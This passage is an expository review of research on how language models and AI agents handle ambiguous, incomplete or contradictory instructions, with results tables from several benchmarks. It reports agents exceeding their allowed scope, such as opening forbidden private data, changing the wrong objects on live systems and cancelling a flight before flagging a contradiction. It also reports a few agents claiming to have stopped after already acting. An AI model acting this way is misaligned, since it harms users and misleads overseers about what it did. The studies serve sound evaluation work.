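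Ambiguity is harder to detect when the request leaves something out. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that users rarely know what information a model lacks, and that a model can answer confidently by assuming values it never asked about. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) separates models that silently invent a missing premise from those that state an assumption, ask for the missing value, give an answer that depends on it, or decline to answer.

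### Early tests

Min and colleagues built AmbigQA in 2020 from an existing collection of questions. Annotators picked out those with several plausible interpretations and wrote a clearer version for each one. For example, "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" could be about basketball or another sport. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) cites later work by Cole and colleagues, who found that variety among a model's repeated answers was a better sign of ambiguity than the model's own check of its answer.

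In 2022, Tamkin and colleagues gave people and models classification tasks whose instructions left the intended rule unclear. The largest models trained with human feedback identified the rule about as well as people did. The test measured whether a model chose the intended rule, so a model could do well without saying that the instructions were ambiguous.

AmbiEnt (Liu et al., 2023) tests how models handle ambiguity through natural language inference, since a sentence with two readings may imply another sentence on only one of them. Liu and colleagues concluded that language models do not handle ambiguity properly. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (Regneri, Scheller and Laue, 2026) reviews later studies, several of which found signs of ambiguity inside the models, though the models still did poorly when prompted to use that information.

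### Filling a gap as the speaker intended

Models can be very good at choosing between readings of a request. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had three models build structures from coloured blocks by writing out coordinates. Some instructions left out a colour or a number. In one, the builder has to stack three green blocks and then "build a yellow stack" next to them. The instruction doesn't give the yellow stack's height, but a cooperative listener would assume three blocks again.

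The instructions came from two simulated speakers. Pragmatic Pia left something out only when the listener could recover it by making the usual assumption. Literal Lisa left things out just as often, but the usual assumption was wrong in eight of her 12 incomplete instructions. Each speaker also gave eight complete instructions. After every attempt the model saw the intended structure, so it could learn to rely on what Lisa said explicitly but be wary of making the usual assumption when she left something out.

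In the first experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each attempt. In the second, they could ask one question per instruction. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5.

| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps filled from context, Pia | 98% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| Gaps filled from context, Lisa | 79% | 70% | 92.4% |
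| Drop in confidence on Lisa's gaps | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| Questions to Pia, per 20 instructions | 0.25 | 11.75 | 8.5 |
| Questions to Lisa, per 20 instructions | 0 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Correct structures when questions were allowed | 73.1% | 85.6% | 89.4% |

The first row counts against the view that models read only form. The instruction "build a yellow stack" does not specify the number three. The models inferred it from the previous structure and from an expectation about what a speaker would bother to say, without examples or instructions on how to fill gaps. They also distinguished a speaker's explicit words from their own inferences. On complete instructions, their confidence stayed above 3.85 with both speakers, so Lisa's errors did not make them distrust what she said explicitly.

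The models may have filled Pia's gaps by following a simpler rule, such as "reuse the last colour or number". Claude's results look rather like the product of such a rule, since it filled Lisa's gaps from context as often as Pia's despite the feedback. GPT and Gemini changed their behaviour, so a fixed rule does not describe them well. The instructions were also short and uniform, and a more varied conversation would be a harder test.

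The models were weakest at adapting to the speaker. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, while asking earns 5 if the model then builds correctly, so guessing scores higher on average only when it has over a 75% chance of being right. The best policy is never to ask Pia and, once Lisa's habits are clear, to ask her about every gap. GPT asked almost no questions, though it had lowered its confidence with Lisa in the first experiment. Gemini asked both speakers about nearly every gap. Claude asked Lisa only one more question than Pia.

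The figures in the table give average scores of about 225 points for Claude, 184 for GPT and 166 for Gemini. A builder who knew both speakers from the start could score 340. Gemini built more accurately than GPT, but it lost so many points by asking questions that its score was lower.

People adapted better than the models. The 40 participants who asked any questions, half of the sample, did so after 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's. They faced no penalty for asking and got no answers, so the comparison with the models is loose.

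Failing to notice incomplete instructions was not the main obstacle for the three models Bila and colleagues studied. In a pilot where asking questions carried no penalty, models asked one on almost every incomplete instruction. But the researchers chose these three partly because their confidence fell on incomplete instructions in the pilot. Llama 3 70B and Grok 4.1 built about as accurately but gave top confidence ratings even when instructions were incomplete, so a capable model may not be good at noticing missing information.

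### Registering a problem and answering anyway

GPT was less confident with Lisa, but it never asked a question. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, looked for the same kind of gap between noticing a problem and acting on it, using science questions with faults that are easy to miss. About a quarter of the questions lack necessary information, and the rest contain contradictions, false premises or nonsense. One question gives a classifier's accuracy, precision and recall on balanced data and asks for its F1 score, a standard combination of precision and recall. GPT-4 computed 0.874. When asked whether the question had a problem, it explained that the three given figures could not all be true.

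The table shows how often each model identified the fault, in percent. The hint was an instruction to say so if anything in the question prevented a valid answer.

| Model | Plain question | With a hint | Asked whether there is a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.2 | 27.8 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0 | 24.5 | 90.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 40.1 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4 | 34.9 | 48.6 | 88.1 |

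The last column probably overstates how well the models detect faults. Every question in the test set has a fault, so a model that always reported one would score 100%, and asking about a problem encourages a model to look for one. Ahn and colleagues also compared 646 pairs of GPT-4 responses in which it had found the fault only when asked. When it wasn't asked, it went straight to the arithmetic in about 35% of the pairs and answered whatever part of the question could be answered in about 25%. These models are old, but GPT-5.5 also noticed flaws in some of Wu and colleagues' impossible tasks and carried on.

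Zhang and colleagues looked for an internal signal of ambiguity in three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, and it was right 91% to 97% of the time. Most of the signal came from one neuron each in Mistral and Gemma, and from three in Llama.

They then altered those neurons while each model processed ambiguous questions it had previously answered without comment. With the neurons altered, Llama declined to answer or asked for clarification on 52% of the AmbigQA questions, Mistral on 18% and Gemma on 13%. Altering all the neurons in the same way raised these figures to between 54% and 69%.

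The probe may be detecting added detail rather than ambiguity, because each clear question was an ambiguous one rewritten to include a detail such as a place or a date. The signal appeared within the first five layers, which would fit such a simple cue. As evidence against this explanation, a probe restricted to the few key neurons correctly classified roughly 89% to 98% of 1,000 ordinary trivia questions as clear, though trivia questions also tend to be detailed. The alteration might also have made the models more cautious in general, because Zhang and colleagues derived it partly from questions the models had declined or queried.

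Regneri and colleagues created ambiguity in the training data instead of using natural questions. They merged pairs of words in collections of recipes and children's stories. "Structalade" replaced "structure" and "marmalade", so it had two unrelated meanings. "Papango" replaced "mango" and "papaya", so it was a general word for both. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on the altered text. For the tests below, they replaced only half of the original words, so the models also learned the ordinary ones.

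To see whether context resolved the new words, they compared activations for sentences like "This is another structalade, like the other one" with activations for versions that named one of the meanings. In the middle layers, the ambiguous words moved towards the meaning named in the sentence. The general words hardly moved, and so stayed underspecified. When the sentence named neither meaning, the ambiguous words leaned towards their more frequent meaning, as expected from the prior in Xie and colleagues' account of prompting.

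The difference between the two kinds of word is hard to interpret. Regneri and colleagues chose mango and papaya for their similarity, and they acknowledge that any movement between them would be hard to detect. The clue was also the ordinary word itself, so a sentence containing "marmalade" would probably look more like other marmalade sentences however the model interpreted "structalade". A model can also discuss fruit without deciding which fruit, so leaving a general word general is not a mistake.

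### The same task given in pieces

People often start with an incomplete request and add details as they go. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how this affects a model's performance. They took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces. In one instruction, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is when he will have 60. The first piece is only "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later pieces give the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate.

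Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It revealed at most one piece per turn and picked whichever fitted the conversation, so a tested model that asked a relevant question could get an answer. The conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or the pieces ran out. The tested models were not told that more information would follow. Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models, with ten runs for each instruction, and simulated more than 200,000 conversations.

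The models also received all the pieces at once, as a list. This control shows whether splitting the instruction had lost information or made the wording harder. The scores below, out of 100, are for GPT-4.1.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces at once | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands for other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
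| Captions for tables of data | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all the models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% when models received the pieces one at a time. The paper also reports the fall as 90% to 65%, which is a smaller relative drop and does not match its full results. When models received all the pieces at once, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the new wording explains little of the loss. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

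Laban and Hayashi measure lost ability and lost consistency separately. For each instruction, they define aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores over the ten runs, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%, so the models could usually still do the task, but much less dependably.

This split between aptitude and unreliability depends on a generous definition of aptitude. On a task marked right or wrong, a model that succeeds in two of ten runs gets the full aptitude score. If a model went from ten successes to two, its aptitude score would stay the same and the entire decline would count as unreliability, but someone who has the conversation only once would have a 20% chance of success.

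The models often attempted a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that answer when new information arrived. In the snowball problem, a model that has been given the hourly rate and the target but not the melting might answer three hours. To reach the right answer, five, it has to discard that first calculation. A further experiment supports this explanation. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 with one piece per turn and 76.6 when the user repeated all the pieces at the end. It scored 90.9 with the same pieces in a fresh conversation, so something in the earlier exchange was still lowering its score after the pieces were repeated.

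Setting the models to choose the most probable token did not solve the problem either, as unreliability remained at around 30 points. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem. A user who has already given details over several turns could therefore reasonably try putting them all into one message in a new conversation.

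The conversations were simulated, not sampled from real ones, and Laban and Hayashi accept that revealing one small piece of information per turn can seem adversarial. They think losses in real conversations are probably larger, because their simulated user always stayed on topic and the conversations always ended with enough information. This is uncertain, since a real user might also notice a wrong assumption and correct it.

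Newer models have a similar problem. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) simulated users who revealed details gradually, changed some of them and switched from one task to a related one. On 200 school mathematics problems, all nine models lost between 16 and 22 points. GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. The losses on database queries were mostly smaller, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only three points. Because the users also changed their minds, these figures can't show whether the original problem has improved or worsened. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports the same kind of drop on questions that require combining several facts.

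### Listing the readings with an answer to each

Saparina and Lapata trained a model to avoid an early commitment by listing up to five readings of a request, each with its own answer. The user can then pick the one she meant without another exchange. They used Qwen3 4B, a small open model, and reinforcement learning with a reward in two parts:

- For an ambiguous request, reward = total match with the valid answers ÷ number of valid answers.
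- For a clear request, reward = match with the one valid answer ÷ number of answers listed.

The first part encourages the model to find every valid answer. If a question has three valid answers and the model finds two, the reward is 2/3, and adding wrong answers does not lower it. The second part discourages needless alternatives. A model that gives the right answer to a clear question along with two others gets only 1/3. For database requests, an answer matches if the query returns the right result. For conversational questions, the match depends on shared words. The training data needs only the valid answers, which are easier to collect than written explanations of each reading.

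The table shows how often models found every valid answer to an ambiguous request, in percent. The second column gives the better of two versions of a much larger Qwen3 model.

| Test | Qwen3 4B, prompted | Qwen3 235B, prompted | Qwen3 4B, trained on example answers | Qwen3 4B, trained with the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational questions | 45.5 | 50.4 | 20.3 | 61.0 |
| Database requests | 3.8 | 18.3 | 58.8 | 74.1 |
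| Database requests from another test | 9.3 | 38.2 | 9.1 | 49.1 |

Prompting even the larger model to look for several readings was not enough. The last row is the most encouraging, because the 4B models had no training on that test. Ordinary training on examples carried over poorly to it, while training with the reward did much better. Saparina and Lapata also found that repeated sampling did not recover the readings. Varied answers can still be a sign that a question is ambiguous, as Cole and colleagues found, even if they don't cover all of its meanings.

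Three annotators checked 30 ambiguous examples from each of the two main datasets to see whether each listed reading explained its answer. They judged that it did in 90% of cases for conversational questions and 92% for database requests. Wrong answers also counted if the reading explained them, so these figures don't measure accuracy. Sometimes the model named the correct reading and then wrote a query that didn't follow it.

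The main weakness is on clear requests. For clear conversational questions, only 40.7% of the answers the trained model listed were correct, compared with 40.6% before training. The second part of the reward therefore seems to have had little effect there, perhaps because Saparina and Lapata trained on three ambiguous examples for every clear one. The test set had 932 clear questions and 123 ambiguous ones. For clear database requests, 74.7% of the listed answers were correct.

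They argue that listing too many readings is safer than silently choosing one. That is reasonable if the user looks at the list before the model acts. But if most of her requests are clear and the model keeps listing alternatives, she may well stop reading them.

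## What agents do when instructions leave something out

An agent given an unclear request acts on the reading it chooses. To study this, researchers take a task that an agent can do, remove one piece of information or make it vague, and leave the rest unchanged. If the agent then does worse, the cause is probably the missing information rather than a lack of skill. *LHAW* uses this method. Three other studies from 2026 examine different kinds of gaps in instructions, how much harm a wrong guess could do, and whether the agent should act at all.

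### One task in seven versions

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 48 tasks from two agent benchmarks. The agents set directory permissions, transcribe audio, schedule meetings or write reports from access logs. Each task has one version with full instructions and six altered versions. Each altered version makes the goal (what the agent should produce), the context (which sources and tools it needs) or the constraints (what it must not do) either ambiguous or missing. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the altered versions and the researchers reviewed them.

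In one task, the full instructions tell the agent to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The ambiguous-goal version tells it to "pick a suitable summary" of the file. The missing-goal version gives the file's location and some restrictions, but no task. In another task, the agent writes a sales report. The full instructions say which source is authoritative and show how to submit the result. The ambiguous-context version refers only to "available task sources", and the missing-context version also leaves out the name of the submission tool.

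The agents have more tools than they need. Some lead to other goals or sources, and others give access to material that the full instructions forbid. The scoring rules are the same for all seven versions. A run is complete if the agent produces the required result and takes the prescribed steps. It is compliant if the agent follows every restriction in the full instructions, including any that its own version leaves out. A run succeeds if it is both complete and compliant.

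Huang and colleagues tested five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in four harnesses (OpenAI's Codex, OpenClaw, NanoBot and NullClaw). Each of the 20 combinations attempted each version of each task three times, which made 48 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 20,160 runs. The table gives the results in percent. The last column shows how often the agent asked for information or permission.

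| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 |

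When the goal or the context was unclear, agents usually kept to the constraints but didn't finish. When the constraints were unclear, agents finished about as often as with full instructions, but they often broke the constraints. With the constraints missing, 77.5% of runs finished the work, but none succeeded. Agents used the most tokens when the context was ambiguous, about 181,000 per run compared with 107,000 with full instructions, perhaps because they were comparing possible sources.

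An agent can break a restriction without leaving any sign of it in the finished product. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the same access-log report 12 times across two harnesses, six times with full instructions and six with ambiguous constraints. All 12 reports were byte-for-byte identical, but the agent had broken the access restrictions in five of the runs.

### A rule the agents never saw

The score of zero for missing constraints is weaker evidence about the agents than it seems. In the meeting-scheduling task, the full instructions forbid the agent to open protected profiles or validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that these contain private data and are not needed. The missing-constraint version removes the ban and the warnings and adds an invitation to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that accepted the invitation failed for breaking a rule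 it had never seen, as a careful human assistant probably would have.

The ambiguous-constraint version is only a slightly fairer test. Its instructions forbid retrieving "clearly credential-bearing or secret material" and leave the agent to decide whether it needs the readiness profile. But the validation packet is described only as something used to complete the final submission, so an agent could reasonably open it and discover the secrets only after opening it. A more cautious agent might have managed without the packet, so the 46.6% compliance rate partly measures restraint.

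The comparison with full instructions is better supported. Huang and colleagues examined GLM-5.3 in Codex on 33 tasks where the restricted tools were available in every version. The agent exposed sensitive data in none of 99 runs with full instructions, 56 of 99 with ambiguous constraints and 98 of 99 with missing constraints. It could evidently avoid these tools when the instructions and tool descriptions prohibited their use, but without clear limits it often treated access to a tool as permission to use it.

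### Questions without answers

Agents that asked a question got no reply, and their runs usually counted as unfinished. This matters most when the instructions omit the goal, because asking is then the only sensible response. For example, an agent told only where a file is would have to guess that the task is to count the file's lines.

Huang and colleagues estimate this penalty by replacing the result of each run that asked a question with the same model and harness's average result on that task under full instructions. The success rate rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing and from 19.4% to 29.1% when context is missing. It rises by less than seven percentage points in each of the other four versions. The estimate is generous because it assumes the answer would restore everything the agent lacked and ignores any restriction the agent broke before asking. Even so, the success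 rate in every altered version stays below half of the 76.5% achieved under full instructions.

Most agents didn't ask about what was missing, and leaving a run unfinished doesn't necessarily mean an agent was being cautious. When the goal was missing, GLM-5.3 in Codex left 112 of the 141 runs examined unfinished without breaking a restriction. It asked a question in 55 of those runs but not in the other 57.

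How often an agent asked for clarification also depended on its harness. Averaged over the altered versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of its NullClaw runs but 3.0% of its OpenClaw runs. The study doesn't isolate the feature of NullClaw that causes this.

### Time limits and unstated steps

Each run had a 300-second limit. Between 4% and 10% of runs hit it, depending on the version, but excluding them raises success rates by at most about three points. The limit matters more for comparisons between models. On the altered versions, DeepSeek V4 Pro ran out of time in 17.5% of its runs, compared with 0.3% for the smaller V4 Flash. V4 Flash's success rate was five points higher, but that may only be because it was faster.

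A larger problem is that a run counts as complete only if the agent both follows the prescribed steps and produces the right result. The full instructions for the sales report start with a step to list the available tools, but the two versions with altered context omit this step. In one run of the access-log task, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a report that passed every check on the output, but the run counted as unfinished because the agent had skipped the tool listing and viewed a preview it didn't need.

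This may explain much of the drop when context is missing. In the close examination of GLM-5.3 in Codex, about 70% of missing-context runs were compliant but unfinished, while 25% failed the output checks. The two figures cover slightly different sets of tasks, but many of the unfinished runs had probably produced an acceptable file. When the goal was missing, 68% of runs failed the output checks, so the work was usually absent or wrong.

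The exact success rates therefore depend heavily on the scoring. Still, agents nearly always kept to clearly stated limits and seldom asked for permission when the limits were unclear. They also asked in fewer than a third of runs when the request contained no goal at all, and that figure does not depend on the scoring.

### Changed rankings and repeated runs

A model that does well with full instructions may do poorly when something is missing. The table shows the average success rate across the four harnesses, in percent. The last three columns average over the six altered versions.

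| Model | Full instructions | Altered versions | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84 | 17.0 | 23.9 | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82 | 13.6 | 21.0 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82 | 24.8 | 39.9 | 11.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 69 | 23.7 | 36.1 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65 | 19.5 | 32.4 | 8.5 |

The two GPT models came first and second with full instructions, narrowly ahead of DeepSeek V4 Flash, but fourth and fifth on the altered versions. The penalty for asking questions doesn't explain this drop, because the order on the altered versions is the same in estimates that give credit for questions. The GPT models may have lost more from unstated steps, and the published averages can't rule this out.

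No harness was best for every model. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success on the altered versions by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. NanoBot had the lowest average of the four harnesses, but GLM-5.3 in NanoBot had the highest average of any model and harness combination, at 30.6%. GPT-5.6 Luna reached only 4.9% in the same harness.

The last two columns show how often at least one of three attempts succeeded (pass@3) and how often all three did (pass^3). Suppose one agent succeeds on exactly one of its three attempts at every task, and another succeeds on all three attempts at a third of the tasks and on none at the rest. Both succeed on 33% of attempts, but the first has a pass@3 of 100% and a pass^3 of 0%, while the second scores 33% on both.

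The harnesses ranked differently depending on the measure. Codex beat NullClaw on average success (22.2% to 19.9%) and on pass@3 (36.1% to 28.1%), but NullClaw led on pass^3 (12.1% to 9.7%). Codex is the better choice for a user who can inspect three attempts and keep the best one. NullClaw is better suited to unattended work, though its pass^3 is too low to rely on.

Repeated runs also suggest that agents given an ambiguous goal often succeed by a lucky guess rather than a settled understanding of the task. Agents ran each case (one task with one model in one harness) three times. With full instructions, they succeeded at least once in 85.0% of cases and all three times in 67.0%, so agents that could do a task at all usually did it every time. With an ambiguous goal, the figures were 39.7% and 10.8%, so agents succeeded all three times in only about a quarter of the cases where they succeeded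 at all.

### Acting on the wrong target

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents in DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software. Mistakes there can do more damage than an unfinished report, since a deleted database may be impossible to recover. The 69 tasks include deleting old branches of a code repository, restarting a service and silencing an alert. Each is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool.

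Every task has one intended safe action. The wording of the request varies in three respects:

- **Intent** has four levels. The clearest states the action fully, and the vaguer ones remove context and add hints that the system is in live use.
- **Target** also has four levels, from a full, unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- **Blast radius**, meaning how far the damage from a mistake would spread, has two levels. The request places the action either on a contained system or on a shared or live one.

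This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings per task and 2,208 in all. The agents ran in isolated containers and could act without asking for approval. Software compared the system before and after each run. It recorded a wrong target if the agent changed an object other than the intended one, and a scope violation if the action was broader or more destructive than necessary. One run can count as both. The table gives percentages of all runs.

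| Harness and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Beyond scope | Either violation | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 38.3 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 44.5 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 20.3 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 31.8 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 1.7 |

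Agents crossed at least one of these boundaries in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, as the table shows. The paper's abstract reports 55.8% to 67.8% because it counts only runs in which the agent acted.

DeepSeek V4 did the most damage because it acted so often. When it acted, it overstepped about 56% of the time, much like three of the other four combinations, but it acted in 83% of runs while those three acted in about half. For the same reason, it also had the highest rate of safe success, so a test that measured only how often the agents did the intended thing would have ranked it first.

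The clarity of the target mattered most. When the request identified a single object, 67.9% of the actions were safe and 9.6% hit a wrong target. When the description fitted several objects, only 8.6% were safe and 75.1% hit a wrong target, about the same error rate as choosing at random among four objects. The agents still acted in 59.5% of the runs with ambiguous descriptions, so they changed something the user had not meant in about 45% of all such runs. Vague intent did less harm, lowering the share of safe actions from 50.9% to 29.4%.

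Agents acted about as often when the request described a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it described a contained one (65.5%). Ji and colleagues conclude that agents respond to what is missing from a request and not to how harmful a mistake would be. But only the wording of the request changed, while the system the agent could inspect stayed the same. The requests that were vaguer about intent also contained hints about live systems, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The result suggests that mentioning danger in the request has little effect, though agents might behave differently if they found signs of danger themselves.

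The harness again affected how often agents asked questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues suggest that Codex makes asking easier, but they did not test this. The extra questions did not make the agent safer overall, since the violation rate was about 32% in both harnesses. Safe success was lower in Codex, so some questions may have replaced correct actions.

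These figures come from small or inexpensive models, and each task counts only one action as right, though an experienced engineer might defend another. The figures would also be misleading as a forecast of accidents, because many real systems require approval for destructive commands.

### When the agent should stop

Neither study gives an agent credit for asking. Huang and colleagues count the run as unfinished when an agent asks, and Ji and colleagues record questions separately from success. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 263 task pairs in which asking or refusing can be the right answer. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other task differs by a single change that gives the agent a reason to stop, such as a missing detail, contradictory instructions, a broken tool or a warning in a file.

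To pass a pair, an agent has to finish the first task and stop on the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and random behaviour scores at most 25%. If the second task involves changing something, the agent must say that it is stopping and also not make the change.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, passing 59.5% of pairs, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Models did the right thing on 80.6% of tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for stopping. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at stopping (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Models that could do the work were no more likely to stop when they should, since a model that completed the first half of a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to pass the second. The study ran each task once per model, so a difference of a few points between models means little.

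An agent may need to stop because an instruction has several meanings. Liu and colleagues give the example "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving messages, deleting them or unsubscribing from mailing lists. The average pass rate across the models is about 39% on pairs of this kind, 51% on pairs with a missing detail and 67% on pairs where the agent lacks a necessary tool. A missing tool is probably easier to notice because the agent can't carry on without it, whereas it can still act on an ambiguous instruction.

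In another case, a user asked an agent to cancel a flight and book a new one, but the conditions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before mentioning the contradiction, which would have left the user with no flight. Their final messages were accurate, so a test that judged only those messages might have passed the models.

On tasks where the agent should have stopped, it stopped properly in 59.9% of runs. In 17.8% it held back from the harmful action but neither refused nor asked, so the user wouldn't know what was wrong. In 19.7% it carried on without warning the user, and in 2.6% it claimed to have stopped but had already acted or, in a few cases, had delivered what it should have withheld.

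Liu and colleagues also found that models were no more careful when a task would change something than when it only required a report. The models stopped correctly on 58.5% of tasks that would change something and 61.8% of those that only required a report. This agrees with the finding about blast radius, and the objection about wording applies less here because the tasks themselves were different.

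Language models wrote all of the tasks and the simulated software. Three people each checked a sample of 100 pairs and judged 94% to 98% of them well designed, but when an agent should stop can be a matter of opinion. In one example of contradictory instructions, a user is travelling to Paris on a certain date and wants a flight leaving Paris the same day. Liu and colleagues treat this as impossible, although the user could be changing planes there.

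### Misreadings and blind guesses

Many of these failures occur because the instructions leave out information, not because the agent misreads them. No reader could work out from "the old one" which of several old objects the user meant, or obey a restriction that nobody had mentioned. As in Xie and colleagues' account of prompting, the model can only fall back on what is usual. A better reader could recognise that it is guessing, and then ask or look for more information. The low rates of asking suggest that many agents fail to do this, as claim (c) holds, particularly where permissions are concerned.

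It is less clear how people would compare, because none of the three studies gave its requests to human workers. Liu and colleagues list this as future work. An engineer who knew the team might understand "the old one" immediately, because she would know things the test withholds from the agent. She might also ask for clarification no more often than Claude Haiku did.

Agents also failed when they had the information they needed. When Ji and colleagues named the target uniquely, 31.4% of actions still went beyond the necessary scope. Not all of these were misreadings, because some requests were vague about the action and some tasks involved shared systems where a small change has wide effects. An agent can understand exactly which service to restart but not know enough about the system to realize that its command will restart the others too.

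Contradictory instructions give the strongest evidence of a problem with meaning, because the contradiction is in the request. Models completed about 90% of the ordinary tasks in these pairs but stopped on only 41% of the contradictory ones. The seven models that cancelled the flight noticed the conflict only after acting. Agents also sometimes failed to stop when the reason to do so appeared during the work. In 74% of those failures, the agent went ahead after a tool had already given it the relevant information. As with the impossible tasks that Wu and colleagues set, the models had the relevant text but failed to act on it in time.

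## Whether agents ask, and what the answers recover

Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-BENCH, so Huang and colleagues could only estimate how much answers would have helped. *LHAW*, a study from Scale AI, measures this directly by comparing agents' success with and without the chance to question a simulated user who knows the missing information.

### Removing information and checking that it mattered

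The 285 incomplete tasks come from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of many different software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro asks for repairs to real code. A language model splits each task's instructions into segments, such as a file name or a threshold, and labels each one as part of the goal, constraints, inputs or context. It also rates how badly a wrong value would damage the result (criticality) and how easily an agent could work out the right one (guessability), using 0, 0.5 or 1 for each:

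priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

If a task fails unless the output file has a particular name, that name has a priority of 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. An equally important input file that the agent could find by listing the folder has a priority of 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The software then deletes one or two segments and edits the remaining text so that it still reads naturally.

These ratings are only predictions, so agents attempt each altered task several times without the missing information. The results determine its class:

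- **Outcome-critical:** every attempt fails.
- **Divergent:** at least one attempt succeeds, but the attempts end in different ways.
- **Benign:** every attempt succeeds.

The researchers discard variants that have become a different but complete task. For example, if "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" loses its age range, an agent that lists all users has done nothing wrong.

A variant's class depends partly on luck. An agent that succeeds on a variant 30% of the time still has about a 34% chance of failing three times in a row, which would put the variant in the outcome-critical class.

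GPT-4.1 plays the user. It is given the original instructions, the altered version and a list of what was removed. If the agent asks for a missing detail, GPT-4.1 supplies it. Otherwise it tells the agent to use its judgement or says it can't remember. A real user might reply more slowly or not know the answer.

### What the answers recovered

The table shows the percentage of tasks on which at least one of three runs succeeded (pass@3). The last column shows the share of runs in which the agent asked a question when it could.

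| Benchmark and model | Full instructions | Incomplete, no asking | Incomplete, asking allowed | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73 |
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97 |
| MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50 |
| TheAgentCompany, Claude Opus 4.5 | 62 | 32 | 39 | 48 |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 | 62 | 34 | 40 | 87 |
| TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Flash | 69 | 32 | 36 | 32 |
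| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88 | 69 | 91 | 81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 79 | 79 | 11 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 87 | 73 | 72 | 0 |

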